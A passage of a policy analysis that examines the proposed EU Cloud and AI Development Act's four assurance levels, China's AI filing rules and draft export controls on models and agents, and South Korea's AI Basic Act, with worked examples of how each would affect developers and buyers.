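Parliament and the Council must agree to the text on an equal footing, according to the European Parliament's summary of the file, *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). On 11 November, Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026) covered lawmakers' push to rely less on foreign providers. A week later, the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) still listed the proposal as legislation in progress. The AI Act's 2026 amendment took about eight months from proposal to publication. At that pace, the new law would enter into force around 1 March 2027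 and apply a year later, but a longer and more disputed text will probably take more time.

### Four levels for public buyers

The proposal creates four "Union assurance levels" for cloud services. Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement* summarises the requirements for each level, and the Commission's text sets out who checks compliance.

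| Level | Main demand | Who checks | Which public bodies need it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Infrastructure in the EU | The provider itself, then a national authority | Those whose work does not affect public order |
| 2 | Demonstrated independence from non-EU countries | An independent auditor, then a national authority | Those whose work affects public order, if a risk assessment chooses this level |
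| 3 | EU ownership, control and personnel | As for level 2 | As for level 2, for more sensitive work |
| 4 | Full transparency and control of the supply chain, with no foreign interference | As for level 2 | The most critical activities, such as defence |

A provider must meet all the requirements of the lower levels to reach a higher one. Location is the easiest requirement to check, but it offers little protection on its own, because the US government can order an American company to switch off servers in Frankfurt. From level 2 upwards, the auditor also examines where the staff work, whether the provider uses data to train AI, its software supply chain and its cybersecurity certificate, according to Wilson Sonsini's *European Commission Publishes Proposal for Act to Reduce Reliance on Foreign Cloud* (2026).

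The certificate could cause a delay like the one to the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. The Commission would like auditors to use a certification scheme for cloud services that the EU's cybersecurity agency has been working on, but the EU has not adopted it.

Member states would decide which level each public activity needs. They would have a year from the law's entry into force to assess the risks, and would reassess them every two years. They would have to consider how sensitive the data is, what would happen if a foreign country gained access to it, and how much harm an interruption would do. If the Commission thinks a state has chosen the wrong level, it could set the level itself. A public body that has to change provider would get up to 12 months to move.

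A public buyer could depart from these rules in exceptional cases if it showed that no recognised service or reasonable alternative exists, that a similar tender in the past year attracted no suitable bidder, or that compliance would cost disproportionately more. Buyers could end up using the last exception often, since the text does not define "disproportionate". If a level 3 service costs 30% more than an American one, one hospital might accept the price and another might claim the exception.

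Private companies would not have to use recognised services at first. But the Commission could later require risk assessments in certain sectors, including energy, banking and health, according to Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026). A bank signing a ten-year cloud contract would therefore need a clause that lets it leave if the rules later apply to it.

### How a provider gets recognised

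A provider applies to the national authority in the member state where it has its main establishment. For levels 2 to 4, it first hires and pays an auditor. The auditor's fee cannot depend on the result, and the auditor cannot have sold the provider related services in the previous year. Providers could still look for a lenient auditor, which is also what critics worry about in the American plans for private verifiers. The European proposal limits this risk better because the national authority receives all the evidence and checks it again.

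The authority has 60 days to assess an accepted application. If it intends to approve the application, the other member states have 60 days to object. If none does, the service counts as recognised throughout the EU. If the authority intends to refuse, it must first give the provider 30 days to comment on its conclusions.

Suppose the law applies from 1 March 2028 and an authority accepts a provider's application that day. The authority would have until 30 April, and the other states until 29 June. A request for more information can normally pause the first period for up to 30 days, which would move the final date to as late as 29 July. If a member state objects and the first authority still wants to approve the application, the objecting state can refer the case to the Commission. The proposal sets no deadline for the Commission's decision, so a disputed application could take much longer.

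Under the proposed timetable, public bodies would have to buy recognised services from 1 March 2028, but the first audited services would probably not be recognised until that summer. Small and medium-sized providers would get level 1 recognition sooner, because all member states would have to accept their self-assessments automatically. Public bodies that need other services would have to rely on the exception for unavailable services. Lawmakers could avoid this delay by letting authorities accept applications six months before the purchasing rules begin.

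### An American model in a Frankfurt data centre

Suppose two large providers each offer a chatbot to European hospitals. An American company owns the first, and European shareholders own the second. Both run the same American AI model on American chips in a Frankfurt data centre and keep a copy of the model's weights there.

| Level | US-owned provider | EU-owned provider |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes |
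| 2 | Possibly, if it can satisfy an auditor that it operates independently of the United States | Yes, if the audit finds no other fault |
| 3 | No, because of its owner | Probably |
| 4 | No, because of its owner | Doubtful, because of its chips and perhaps the model |

Setting up a German subsidiary would not help the first provider at level 3, because that level depends on who controls the company. FleishmanHillard's *Beyond the headlines* (2026) reports doubts that the large American cloud companies could pass a level 3 audit given the US CLOUD Act, which lets American authorities demand data that American providers store abroad.

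The Commission could open level 3 to providers from a country that meets six conditions. The country must:

- have an EU decision that its data protection is adequate;
- have no measures that let it control a provider in a way that conflicts with EU rules on access to non-personal data;
- have no measures to make a provider disrupt its service, or obey sanctions that European law does not accept;
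- have no measures to stop a provider from supplying state-of-the-art technology;
- keep its market open to European cloud providers;
- give them equal access to its public contracts.

The United States would almost certainly fail the fourth condition, since the June order stopped Anthropic from supplying its newest models abroad. The US government could still reimpose the order, and the condition concerns the measures a country has in place. Britain or Japan might have a better chance, and the Commission discussed its plans with both. The Commission would have to suspend or change its decision if a country stopped meeting the conditions, so a British provider's access to level 3 would depend partly on laws outside its control.

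The second provider might also fail to qualify for level 4. According to FleishmanHillard, some people argue that no provider can reach this level without full control over its chips. If they are right, no advanced AI service could qualify until Europe makes competitive processors, and defence ministries would have to use the exceptions.

The example also shows a weakness at level 3. The proposal counts remote access to an AI system as a cloud service, but it excludes the system and its model from the definition. The second provider could therefore earn a level 3 certificate for a chatbot whose most important part, the model, comes from a company under American control. An auditor who looks at the software supply chain might still ask about the model, but the provider would have a good argument that the definition puts it out of scope.

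If the American government issued another order like the one in June, the second provider could probably keep its existing copy running for a while. That copy might not receive updates or repairs, and American export rules can still apply to US-made items after they leave the country. A provider that only passed prompts to the developer's own servers would lose the model at once. A hospital could not tell from the certificate which kind of provider it was using.

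Lawmakers could fix this without banning American models. Each certificate could name the model, state whether the provider holds a copy, and specify how long the provider may use it if the developer withdraws. An open-weight model would do well by these criteria. The proposal already directs governments to encourage open-source components. Jones Day's *European Commission's Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* (2026) calls this principle a structural challenge to companies that sell proprietary software.

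A model's origin would matter more under a separate rule for buying innovative cloud services and AI systems. Buyers would have to give bidders credit for using European technology, and the Commission suggests a maximum of 15 points out of 120. A European bidder with all 15 points would beat an American bidder with none if it trailed by fewer than 15 points on the other criteria. The proposal also says the European technology criterion must not be decisive, but any criterion can decide a close contest, so losing bidders would have an obvious ground for a legal challenge.

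### What buyers and sellers would gain

A hospital can compare the prices and speed of two cloud services, but can rarely work out whether a foreign court or ministry could interrupt them. With the levels, it would have a simple answer based on an audit. Customers could also claim compensation for losses caused by a provider breaking the rules.

Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services* reports the Commission's argument that providers could prove how sovereign their services are "on the basis of clear criteria". A provider would go through one procedure instead of meeting different national schemes. Hogan Lovells' *The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* traces the idea to one of those schemes, France's SecNumCloud. The procedure is much more predictable than the June order because it would give cloud providers published requirements,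 deadlines and a right to respond.

However, a provider would know how to reach each level but not which level its customers will need. One member state might put hospital records at level 2 and another at level 3. The US-owned provider in the example could then sell to hospitals in one country but not the other, and a new risk assessment two years later could reverse either decision. The Commission plans to publish a common method for these assessments. The method would make the results easier to predict if it included worked examples for common services such as hospital records and tax systems.

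The criteria could also change. The Commission would have to review them at least every 18 months and could amend them unless Parliament or the Council objected, normally within two months. Regular reviews make sense for a fast-moving technology, but they could disrupt investments. The Commission's target for 2030 is for operators to obtain all the permits for a data centre in less than 18 months, so a company could design one for level 3 and face revised criteria before it had permission to build. Allowing recognised services to keep their level for, say, three years after any change would protect such investments, with an exception for serious new dangers.

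### Is nationality a fair test?

The International Center for Law and Economics, a US research centre, objects to judging providers by their nationality and believes existing tools are enough. Peters (2026), in *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation*, raises a similar objection on behalf of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Amazon and Google. The association has a commercial interest in the matter, but its objection may still be valid.

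A provider's nationality is an imperfect measure of risk. A European-owned provider might have staff, customers and bank accounts in the United States that American authorities could use to put pressure on it. An American provider might leave the encryption keys with its European customers, so that it could not read their data even under a court order. A test based only on ownership would rate the first provider as safer, even if the second protected its customers' data better.

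Encryption does not prevent a cut-off, though. An American parent company has to obey a lawful order from its government, whatever it has promised its customers in Europe. Ownership is relevant to that risk, and the June order showed how quickly a cut-off can happen. The proposal doesn't rely on ownership alone, since a European provider has to pass the same audit, and the conditions for level 3 cover a foreign country's laws.

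Whether existing tools are enough depends on which risk they are meant to address. EU law already protects personal data, sets cybersecurity duties and makes it easier for customers to change cloud providers. These rules would help a city council that had several months to move its files. They would help much less if the service stopped suddenly, especially if the obvious alternatives were also American companies. Public buyers could write stronger contracts that provide for backup copies and a second supplier, and many should do so whatever happens to the proposal. But a small council has little bargaining power against a company with a large market share, so a common standard would help it more than advice to negotiate.

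The rules may also conflict with international trade law. Under a World Trade Organization agreement, the EU has promised to open many public contracts to American and other foreign bidders. The Commission relies on an exception for measures necessary to protect public order. This is easy to justify for police or defence systems, but it would be harder to justify if member states put routine services, such as library catalogues, at level 3.

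Other critics think the proposal would change too little. Kristina Irion and Zuzanna Warso argue in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026), a report for the digital policy organisation Open Future, that the framework is likely to preserve the status quo. They object that it treats dependence as a problem of information security and that its threshold of "public order" leaves many public activities outside the stricter rules. The Commission itself expects that most public services will not need the highest levels. For those services, an American company with a European data centre could remain the default supplier.

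Both criticisms can be correct because they concern different levels. Level 3 would exclude American providers almost completely, while level 1 would require little that they don't already offer. The effect on the market would therefore depend mostly on how many activities governments put at level 3 or above, which the proposal leaves open. Governments could reasonably reserve level 3 for services whose interruption would endanger people within hours or days, such as emergency dispatch, and require a tested backup for the rest.

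### Austria's offer to Anthropic

To reduce the dependence more directly, Austria asked the EU in June 2026, after the American order, to explore hosting Anthropic, with an offer of "legal certainty, market access, capital".

Legal certainty was the most relevant part of the offer, since Anthropic had just lost two products to an unpublished decision. The AI Act's procedures are more predictable, but the EU could not promise complete certainty while the rules on recalls and the length of investigations remain so unsettled. Settling them would make the offer more convincing and also benefit developers that stay abroad.

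Market access is a weaker reason to move, because Anthropic can already sell to Europeans from the United States. Moving could help it qualify for contracts at level 3, but only if Europeans gained control of the company, so opening offices in Vienna under an American parent would not be enough.

Under the proposed Act, the Commission could designate "frontier AI priority projects", and the EU would at least match the computing time that member states contribute to them, as far as it has capacity. Each project would need at least three participating member states and an organisation eligible for EU funding, so Austria could not arrange one alone. Frontier data centres cost so much that most of the money would have to come from private investors.

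The same proposal would make it easier to build data centres. Member states would have to designate zones where a single basic permit covers most of what a project needs, and authorities would have to finish the remaining procedure within 12 months of a complete application. This would give developers of any nationality a form of legal certainty they could use in their financial planning.

American law would also make the move itself difficult. While the June order was in force, Anthropic would have needed a licence to take the two models to Europe. Its American employees could have moved, but not with the models' weights. Since then, Anthropic has signed the White House accord and circulated a draft bill in Congress, which suggests it prefers to seek legal certainty in the United States.

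### Dependence on American chips and clouds

Even if Anthropic moved successfully, it would still need American chips and probably American cloud services. This is a serious objection to moving, but relying on American chips would affect the company very differently from relying on American cloud services.

A cloud provider can stop a service within minutes. If Anthropic moved to Vienna but rented its computing power from Amazon, the American government could order Amazon to cut it off, so the move would achieve little. European cloud companies could take over some of the work, but with about 15% of the market they might not have enough advanced chips for a frontier developer.

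Chips that a company already owns keep working when their manufacturer stops selling to it. Suppose a developer replaces a fifth of its chips each year and the US government blocks all new sales. The developer would still have 80% of its capacity after one year and 40% after three, or more if it kept old chips running. It could keep serving customers while it looked for other suppliers, but it could not stay at the frontier, because a competitor that tripled its capacity every year would have 27 times its original capacity after three years.

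Moving to Europe could protect a developer's existing customers from a sudden shutdown if the developer owned its data centres or rented them from European companies. The move would not give Europe lasting control over frontier AI. The EU could get much of the same protection at lower cost by paying for European data centres that hold copies of several models, including open-weight ones, and by negotiating the right to keep using those models. American developers would want strong security for their weights before they agreed, and they would need a US licence if the US government restricted exports again, so an agreement would have to be in place before the next dispute.

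## China's filing rules for AI services and its draft export controls

Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba make some of the open-weight models that a European data centre could keep as a fallback. China regulates these companies when they offer AI services to the public at home and when they export AI technology. It has introduced its domestic rules one type of product at a time since 2021. On 16 October 2026, two ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the list of technologies whose export China prohibits or restricts.

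### Reports to the authorities before launch

The Carnegie Endowment (2023), a US think tank, identified three sets of rules as China's most concrete and important AI regulations at the time. The first, from 2021, covers recommendation algorithms, which choose what people see in a feed. The second, from 2022, covers synthetically generated content. The third was a 2023 draft on generative AI that led to the Interim Measures for generative AI services. Controlling information was a central goal of all three.

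CoinGeek's *China proposes new regulations for generative AI focusing on data security evaluation* describes proposed guidelines that would require developers to send the authorities a detailed security report before a mainstream launch. This is formally a filing requirement, but it would work like a licence if officials can reject the report.

Officials may be able to delay a launch without refusing it. Suppose a company submits its report on 1 March for a launch on 1 April, and on 20 March it receives questions that take three weeks of new tests to answer. The company misses its launch date and has no refusal to appeal. A filing system without a review deadline can therefore be less predictable than a licensing system with one.

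The same guidelines, from China's information security standards committee, barred developers from using a source of training data if more than 5% of it was illegal or harmful. According to CoinGeek, such content included support for terrorism and content "undermining national unity and social stability". Developers also had to avoid material censored on the Chinese internet, respect intellectual property and get people's permission to use their biometric data.

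CoinGeek noted that it was unclear how the 5% figure would be measured. Suppose a company checks 1,000 pages from a website and finds 40 that break the rules. Its estimate is 4%, with a 95% margin of error from about 2.8% to 5.2%, so the whole website might still fail. Checking 10,000 pages would narrow the range to between 3.6% and 4.4%. But a bigger sample would not help if an official read the pages more strictly and counted 5.5%. The company cannot foresee how officials will count because "social stability" has no fixed boundary.

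These data rules would be especially hard for foreign developers to meet because they normally train one model for the whole world, on data that may include much material that China censors. They could filter the model's answers for Chinese users, but they could not remove a source from a model they had already trained. They would probably have to train a separate version, which would be worthwhile only if the Chinese market justified the cost. A Chinese company that built its service on a foreign open-weight model could also struggle to show that the training data met the rules, since developers often publish a model's weights without that data.

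Zhang (2024) argued in *The Promise and Perils of China’s Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that the Interim Measures and similar laws gave the Chinese public little protection and did more to help the industry, by conveying information and coordinating the people involved. This differs from the common view that the rules are mainly restrictive. Even a law that officials rarely enforce can help in this way, for example by showing local governments and investors that the state wants the industry to grow. Zhang's argument does not contradict Carnegie's, because a state can control political content strictly while treating other harms leniently.

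### New rules for each new product

Some of China's more recent rules seem to go beyond encouragement. On 10 April 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and four other agencies issued a regulation on AI services that imitate human interaction, such as AI companions. The newsletter aisafetychina reports in *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* that the final version is softer overall than the December 2025 draft but protects children more strictly.

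Companies had about seven months from the draft to the start date of 15 July 2026, but only about three from the final text. This is far shorter than the transition periods in the EU AI Act. The draft gave companies early warning, but a company that had built everything the draft required would have done some unnecessary work. *Notes from the Asia Pacific region*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that some major platforms suspended human-like role-play features pending further review.

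On 3 April, a week before the companion rules appeared, ten agencies issued trial measures on the ethical review of AI research and technology, according to Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*. The measures build on a system that makes institutions primarily responsible for reviewing their own work. On the same day, the Cyberspace Administration published draft rules for digital avatars, which DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China* summarises. The draft would require providers to label avatars clearly and protect people's likenesses, reputations and personal information. A company that makes an AI companion with an animated face could therefore have had to study three new documents published within eight days, one of them still a draft.

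IAPP reports that financial regulators are drafting additional guidelines for banks and insurers, which would file "external model deployments" with the Cyberspace Administration. A risk-control committee would have to approve high-risk uses, and the companies could not train models on personal information. A developer selling to a bank would need to satisfy both the bank's committee and the internet regulator.

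Regulating one product at a time lets the government respond quickly and write fairly specific rules, since each rule covers a narrow service. However, developers can't tell which product will be regulated next. A company could reduce this risk by keeping good records of its training data and tests, which most future rules would probably require in some form, but it can't know how regulators will want the records presented.

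### The Cybersecurity Law and plans for an AI law

China has no general AI law. Its legislature instead amended the 2017 Cybersecurity Law, and the changes took effect on 1 January 2026. The new Article 20 commits the state to supporting AI innovation while strengthening ethical governance, risk prevention and security supervision. Caixin Global's *China amends cybersecurity law to add first ever AI clause* (2025) describes using existing laws as a flexible approach.

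Article 20 sets no detailed duties, so it does little to help developers plan. It matters more to regulators. Zhang Yanlai, a lawyer cited by Caixin Global, says it provides a legal foundation for future rules on AI safety. According to Inside Privacy's *China amends cybersecurity law and incident reporting regime*, the amendments also expanded enforcement, and regulators have clarified how infrastructure operators in China must report incidents.

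The National People's Congress, China's legislature, included AI legislation in its work plans for both 2025 and 2026. It has published no official draft, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*. Scholars have written several drafts, including a model law led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. A group based at Nanjing University proposed a short "basic law" of principles that would leave the specifics to later regulations.

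A short law could pass sooner and would not go out of date as quickly, but it would leave developers dependent on the same agencies and stream of product rules as now. It could still help them by including a few procedural guarantees, such as a deadline for answering a filing, written reasons for a refusal and a way to appeal. None of these would require legislators to predict how the technology will develop.

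### What the export draft covers

China has kept a catalogue of technologies it prohibits or restricts for export since 2001. Companies may not export prohibited technologies, but can apply for a licence to export restricted ones. In a notice of 16 October, the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue (商务部, 2026). Of these, 23 concern AI, including models, agents, computing clusters and information processing, and the other 17 concern medicine and solar power.

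A model's training data can be enough to subject it to export controls under the draft. The draft would prohibit the export of models trained on China's "core data", which Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) describes as key sensitive national data, and restrict the export of models trained on "important data". These rules would apply regardless of a model's size, so the draft could block the export of a small model trained on military records while allowing the export of a much larger chatbot.

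Two of the proposed controls concern hacking, the danger that prompted the US order on Fable 5. The draft would prohibit exports of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and restrict exports of technology that uses AI to find software vulnerabilities. Treating the two differently makes sense because defenders also need to find vulnerabilities. It is less clear how a company should classify a general-purpose model that can do both.

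A model's core technology would also be restricted if it met any one of three criteria, which Rong Zhihui (2026) lists in the Chinese magazine *Nanfengchuang*:

- training took at least 10^26 operations;
- the model has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- its capabilities rank among the top ten in the world.

The second criterion, parameter count, can cover models that the first would miss. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count towards training compute. A model that used 50 billion of its 2 trillion parameters for each token and trained on 30 trillion tokens would need about 6 × (5 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 operations. That is less than a tenth of the Chinese compute threshold and below the European one. The second criterion is also very predictable, because the developer knows the parameter count before training starts.

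The ranking criterion is much less predictable. A developer can't know its model's rank until it has tested the finished model, and different tests produce different rankings. A model's rank also depends on other companies. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, a model in twelfth place behind them would have moved into the top ten without changing. The government benefits because a ranking, unlike a fixed compute threshold, never goes out of date. The ministries could keep that advantage and help developers by naming the ranking they will use and fixing a model's status on the day its developer applies.

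Rong applies the criteria to four models. Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0 all have more than 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion, but Rong places it in the world's top ten. DeepSeek has already published the model's weights, so an exemption for public technology covers it, as it does the open versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max. The exemption does not cover ERNIE 5.0, which is closed.

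For agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, Rong reports another set of criteria. Technology that reaches the level in any row of this table would be restricted:

| Ability | Level at which the restriction applies |
|---|---|
| Planning | Breaks a task into at least 20 steps, with at least 80% accuracy, and completes at least 90% of the steps |
| Working together | At least 60 agents at once, with at least 85% consistency, in no more than twice the time one agent needs |
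| Using tools | At least 200 outside tools, chosen correctly at least 90% of the time, with at least 90% success when combining three or more |

The draft would prohibit the export of high-performance agents built specifically or mainly for critical information infrastructure, defence or core government work. A company that adapts an agent for a ministry might therefore lose the chance to export it. The percentage of steps an agent completes also depends heavily on the test. An agent could complete 95% of the steps in booking a trip but only 70% in repairing a program, so a developer would need to know which tasks count.

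### Using a model from abroad and moving it abroad

The draft controls the transfer of restricted technology out of China. It leaves alone foreign customers who use a restricted model through a website, app or API, whereas the US order of June treated remote use as an export. The Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) explained the difference in answers to journalists the same day:

| What a Chinese developer does with a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
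|---|---|
| Lets foreign customers use it through a website, app or API, or as an online software service | Not covered |
| Puts a lightweight version on a user's own device | Not covered |
| Installs it on the developer's own cloud abroad | Covered, but an automatic licence may be available |
| Installs it on a foreign customer's servers | Covered, so the developer needs a licence |

ERNIE 5.0's developer could therefore sell answers to a bank in Singapore without a licence, but would need one to install the model in the bank's data centre. This rule is easy to understand, and a developer can tell whether it needs a licence without identifying every user's nationality. The rule also suits the Chinese government, because developers can keep earning money abroad while their best models stay on servers that Chinese officials can reach.

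The rule does little to stop foreign competitors from using a model's answers to train their own models, known as distillation. The government may have decided that sales abroad matter more, or it may return to the question. In July, Reuters reported that officials had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about possible limits on overseas access to the most advanced models, including some the companies had not yet released (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026). Foreign customers therefore can't count on the exclusion of online services being permanent.

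### Open models and automatic licences

The controls would not apply to technology that is already public through an open-source release or an academic paper. This is sensible, since requiring a licence could not make it private again. The exemption would probably not cover the unpublished technology behind an open model, such as training software that the developer kept private when it released the model's weights.

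Caixin's Chinese-language site (财新网, 2026) pointed out that future open releases would qualify for automatic licences, whereas models that are already open need no licence. The ministry said that with an automatic licence, companies could in most cases export as soon as they filed a report. It offered the same procedure to companies that run their own computing centres abroad, have chips made there, do joint research using foreign resources or take part in setting international standards.

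If the licence is automatic, this is little more than a filing duty and would delay an open release by at most a few days. But developers would still need a licence for each release, so the government could later slow open releases by ending automatic licensing, without creating a new control. It could give developers more certainty by letting a licence take effect if it made no decision within, say, three working days.

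Yuyuan Tantian (2026), a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster China Central Television, argues that openness improves safety. Testing a model costs far less than training it, and open weights let researchers anywhere, including government testers in other countries, look for problems. The argument is sound about testing, but it does not cover what happens after a tester finds a serious danger in a model that nobody can withdraw.

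The ministry also promised more help with exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization for training, shared technology and joint rules. It said the controls were not aimed at any country. Even if that is true, companies in member countries might get Chinese technology more easily than competitors elsewhere.

### Registration before the final list

The public could comment on the draft until 15 November, and the ministries do not appear to have published a final list by early December. Until they do, exporters must register before exporting any listed technology. This applies when they transfer ownership to a foreign party, license the technology for use abroad, or come under foreign ownership or control. The ministry can also require registration in other cases by notice.

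The registration duty began on the day of the announcement and included exports already under way. If a company had signed a licensing deal on 10 October and planned to deliver the technology on 1 November, it had to register before delivery. On the form, the company gives the parties, the destination, the technology and its use, and the expected value. The notice lists no grounds for refusing a registration, but it also sets no deadline for processing one.

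Yuyuan Tantian reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had both completed registration by 22 October, six days after the announcement, and had gone ahead with open releases and overseas licensing. Foreigners could already use DeepSeek's models, as ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) points out, so the registration concerned the transfer of technology. Yuyuan Tantian was defending the policy, and both companies are prominent. A small company with an unfamiliar product might wait longer.

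Each exporter has to judge for itself whether its technology is on the list, although it can consult the ministries. This is easy for a model with 3 trillion parameters and much harder for an agent whose success rate varies between 85% and 95%. While registration is quick, a cautious company will register even if it is unsure. Once restricted technologies need a licence, a wrong guess will have more serious consequences.

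The ministry's claim that the technical criteria and simplified procedures make its policy more transparent and predictable is largely fair. The ministries consulted major companies before publishing the draft, and two lawyers who took part, Liu Jing and Liu Hongmei of Dacheng, told Yuyuan Tantian that the final text reflected many of the companies' concerns. Their main concern now is whether clearer operating guidance will follow. The ministries also promise to remove technologies that are no longer advanced from the list, but have not committed to a timetable. An annual review would be more useful to a company planning a two-year project.

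### The sale of Manus

The requirement to register a change of control closely matches a case from the previous year. Manus, an AI agent developed in China, attracted wide attention in spring 2025, and the company behind it moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore that summer. In December Meta announced that it would buy the company for between $2 billion and $2.5 billion. According to Rong, Chinese ministries opened an investigation within two weeks. In April 2026 the office that reviews foreign investment for security risks prohibited the deal and ordered the parties to undo it. Manus announced in August that it was independent again.

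The government got the result it wanted, but only after the company had moved abroad and agreed to a sale. Under the new registration rule, officials would probably have learned of the plan when ownership of the technology first passed to a foreign entity, months before Meta's offer. A State Council regulation on outbound investment, in force since 1 July 2026, also covers the movement of companies and their shares.

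Earlier notice could also help buyers and founders. Meta and Manus spent about eight months on a deal that failed. A published list would have let their lawyers check Manus's planning and tool use against specific criteria before they signed, but they still would not have known whether a licence was likely. The draft gives measurable criteria for when a technology needs a licence, and the ministries could add guidance on what they consider when deciding whether to grant one.

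Foreign customers have to plan for the same uncertainty. A European hospital that uses a Chinese model through an API is outside the draft's controls, but the developer or the Chinese government could cut off its access. Running a copy on the hospital's own servers would be much safer, but the developer would need a Chinese licence to supply one if the model is closed and above the thresholds. The hospital could avoid the problem by choosing a model whose weights are already public, though the developer might not release the weights of the next version.

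## South Korea's and Japan's AI laws

South Korea and Japan have AI developers, but the most capable models their companies can buy come from abroad. Each country has a general AI law that supports industry and places duties on companies. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, sets specific duties, but the government is deferring most penalties for at least a year. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 has no penalties and relies on guidance.

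### High-impact AI in South Korea

The Basic Act's most detailed duties concern high-impact AI, meaning systems that could significantly affect human life, safety or fundamental rights and that companies or public bodies use in certain areas. According to CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), these areas include energy, drinking water, health care, transport, hiring, loans and school assessment, and the government can add others by decree.

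Before offering a product, a company must work out whether it is high-impact, and it can ask the Ministry of Science and ICT to confirm. If the product is high-impact, the company must:

- manage the risks under a written plan;
- explain the system's results, its main criteria and its training data, as far as this is technically feasible;
- protect users;
- assign people to oversee the system;
- keep documents that show it has done all this.

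The company should also try to assess how the product affects fundamental rights. It faces no penalty if it doesn't, but public bodies must give priority to products that have been assessed.

Few products have to meet these duties. Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, explains that the ministry used its guidelines to exclude most systems that leave the decision to a person. For example, software that rejects job applicants automatically would be covered, but software that ranks them for a recruiter probably would not. The ministry said that little besides highly automated self-driving cars is covered today. Park, a law professor in Seoul, sits on the president's AI council and has long argued for amending the act.

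The transparency duties affect many more companies. Companies must tell users in advance that a product relies on generative or high-impact AI, and label what generative AI produces. A logo on the screen is enough inside a chatbot, but a downloaded image needs a mark that people or machines can read, and a realistic fake needs a mark that people can recognise. Companies still struggle with these detailed rules. 조 (2026), in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*, reported that 212 of the 461 online questions to the ministry's help desk by late September were about transparency.

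### Who has to protect whom

The Korean act regulates "AI business operators", who must protect "users". If one company develops hiring software, a second resells it and a third uses it to choose between applicants, the Korean ministry's guidelines treat the first two as operators and the third as a user they must protect. The applicants get little protection beyond the optional impact assessment. Under the EU AI Act, the developer and the employer both have duties that protect the applicants.

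The ministry chose this reading to avoid burdening every company that uses AI. It spares employers but gives some duties to companies that can't easily carry them out, such as a small reseller that may have to monitor software running on someone else's premises. Park also notes that the guidelines do not bind the courts, and thinks "AI use business operator" more naturally means the employer. If a judge agreed, companies that had relied on the guidelines would suddenly have duties.

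Businesses are still uneasy about how the act treats AI they use internally. Lee Kwang-wook, a lawyer who advises companies on the act, wrote in August that an employer does not become an operator just because its employees use AI to summarise internal documents. Two months later the Federation of Korean Industries asked for 19 changes to the rules, complaining that AI for internal use faces the same regulation as services for customers, according to the newspaper Busan Ilbo. An exemption for internal use in the act itself would give companies more certainty than a guideline.

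### The compute threshold and the domestic representative

The act sets separate safety duties for very large AI systems. These duties apply only to systems that took at least 10^26 operations to train, use state-of-the-art technology, and could have a broad and significant effect on life, physical safety or fundamental rights. Developers must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to accidents, and submit the results to the ministry.

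A developer below the compute threshold knows it is exempt, unlike in the EU, where the Commission can also classify smaller models as a systemic risk. A developer above the threshold can't be as sure whether the duties apply to it, because the other two criteria require judgement. When Park wrote in early 2026, no Korean model had reached 10^26 operations, while estimates put a few American ones above it. In practice, the duties therefore let South Korea get safety information from foreign developers without burdening its own.

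To make foreign companies easier to reach, the act requires some of those without an address or office in South Korea to appoint a domestic representative. According to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters, a company must do this if it meets any one of these criteria:

- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won ($662 million) in the previous year;
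- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won ($6.6 million) in the previous year;
- an average of at least one million daily users in South Korea over the last three months of the previous year;
- a past fine for disobeying a ministry order under the act.

The representative submits the company's safety results and can ask the ministry to confirm whether a product is high-impact. If the representative breaks these rules, the law treats the breach as the company's own. Digital Today reported that OpenAI, which already had a representative under Korean privacy law, said it would also comply with the AI act's requirement.

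IAPP's *South Korea’s AI act designed to be all roar, no bite* argues that these thresholds shield all but the largest foreign technology companies. That is an exaggeration, because a company is covered if it meets any one criterion, and a successful start-up can earn $6.6 million from AI. The first three criteria are also predictable, since a company can check them against its own accounts and user numbers each January.

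### Small fines and a long warning

The maximum fine under South Korea's law is 30 million won, or about $20,000. For a company with revenue of 1 trillion won, that is 0.003% of revenue. The EU's maximum fine for the same company would be at least 30 billion won, a thousand times as much, if it broke the EU's rules on general-purpose models.

A company can be fined directly for failing to tell users about AI or to appoint a representative. A company that breaches the high-impact duties can be fined only if it then disobeys a formal order to correct the problem, according to Chambers' *Doing Business In* (2026). This is fairer to a company that misunderstood the rules, but it weakens the incentive to comply before officials notice.

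The ministry can also order a company to suspend a service, and obeying could cost the company far more than the fine. A foreign developer that ignored the order would risk its reputation and its relations with the Korean government, but the fine would hardly matter to it.

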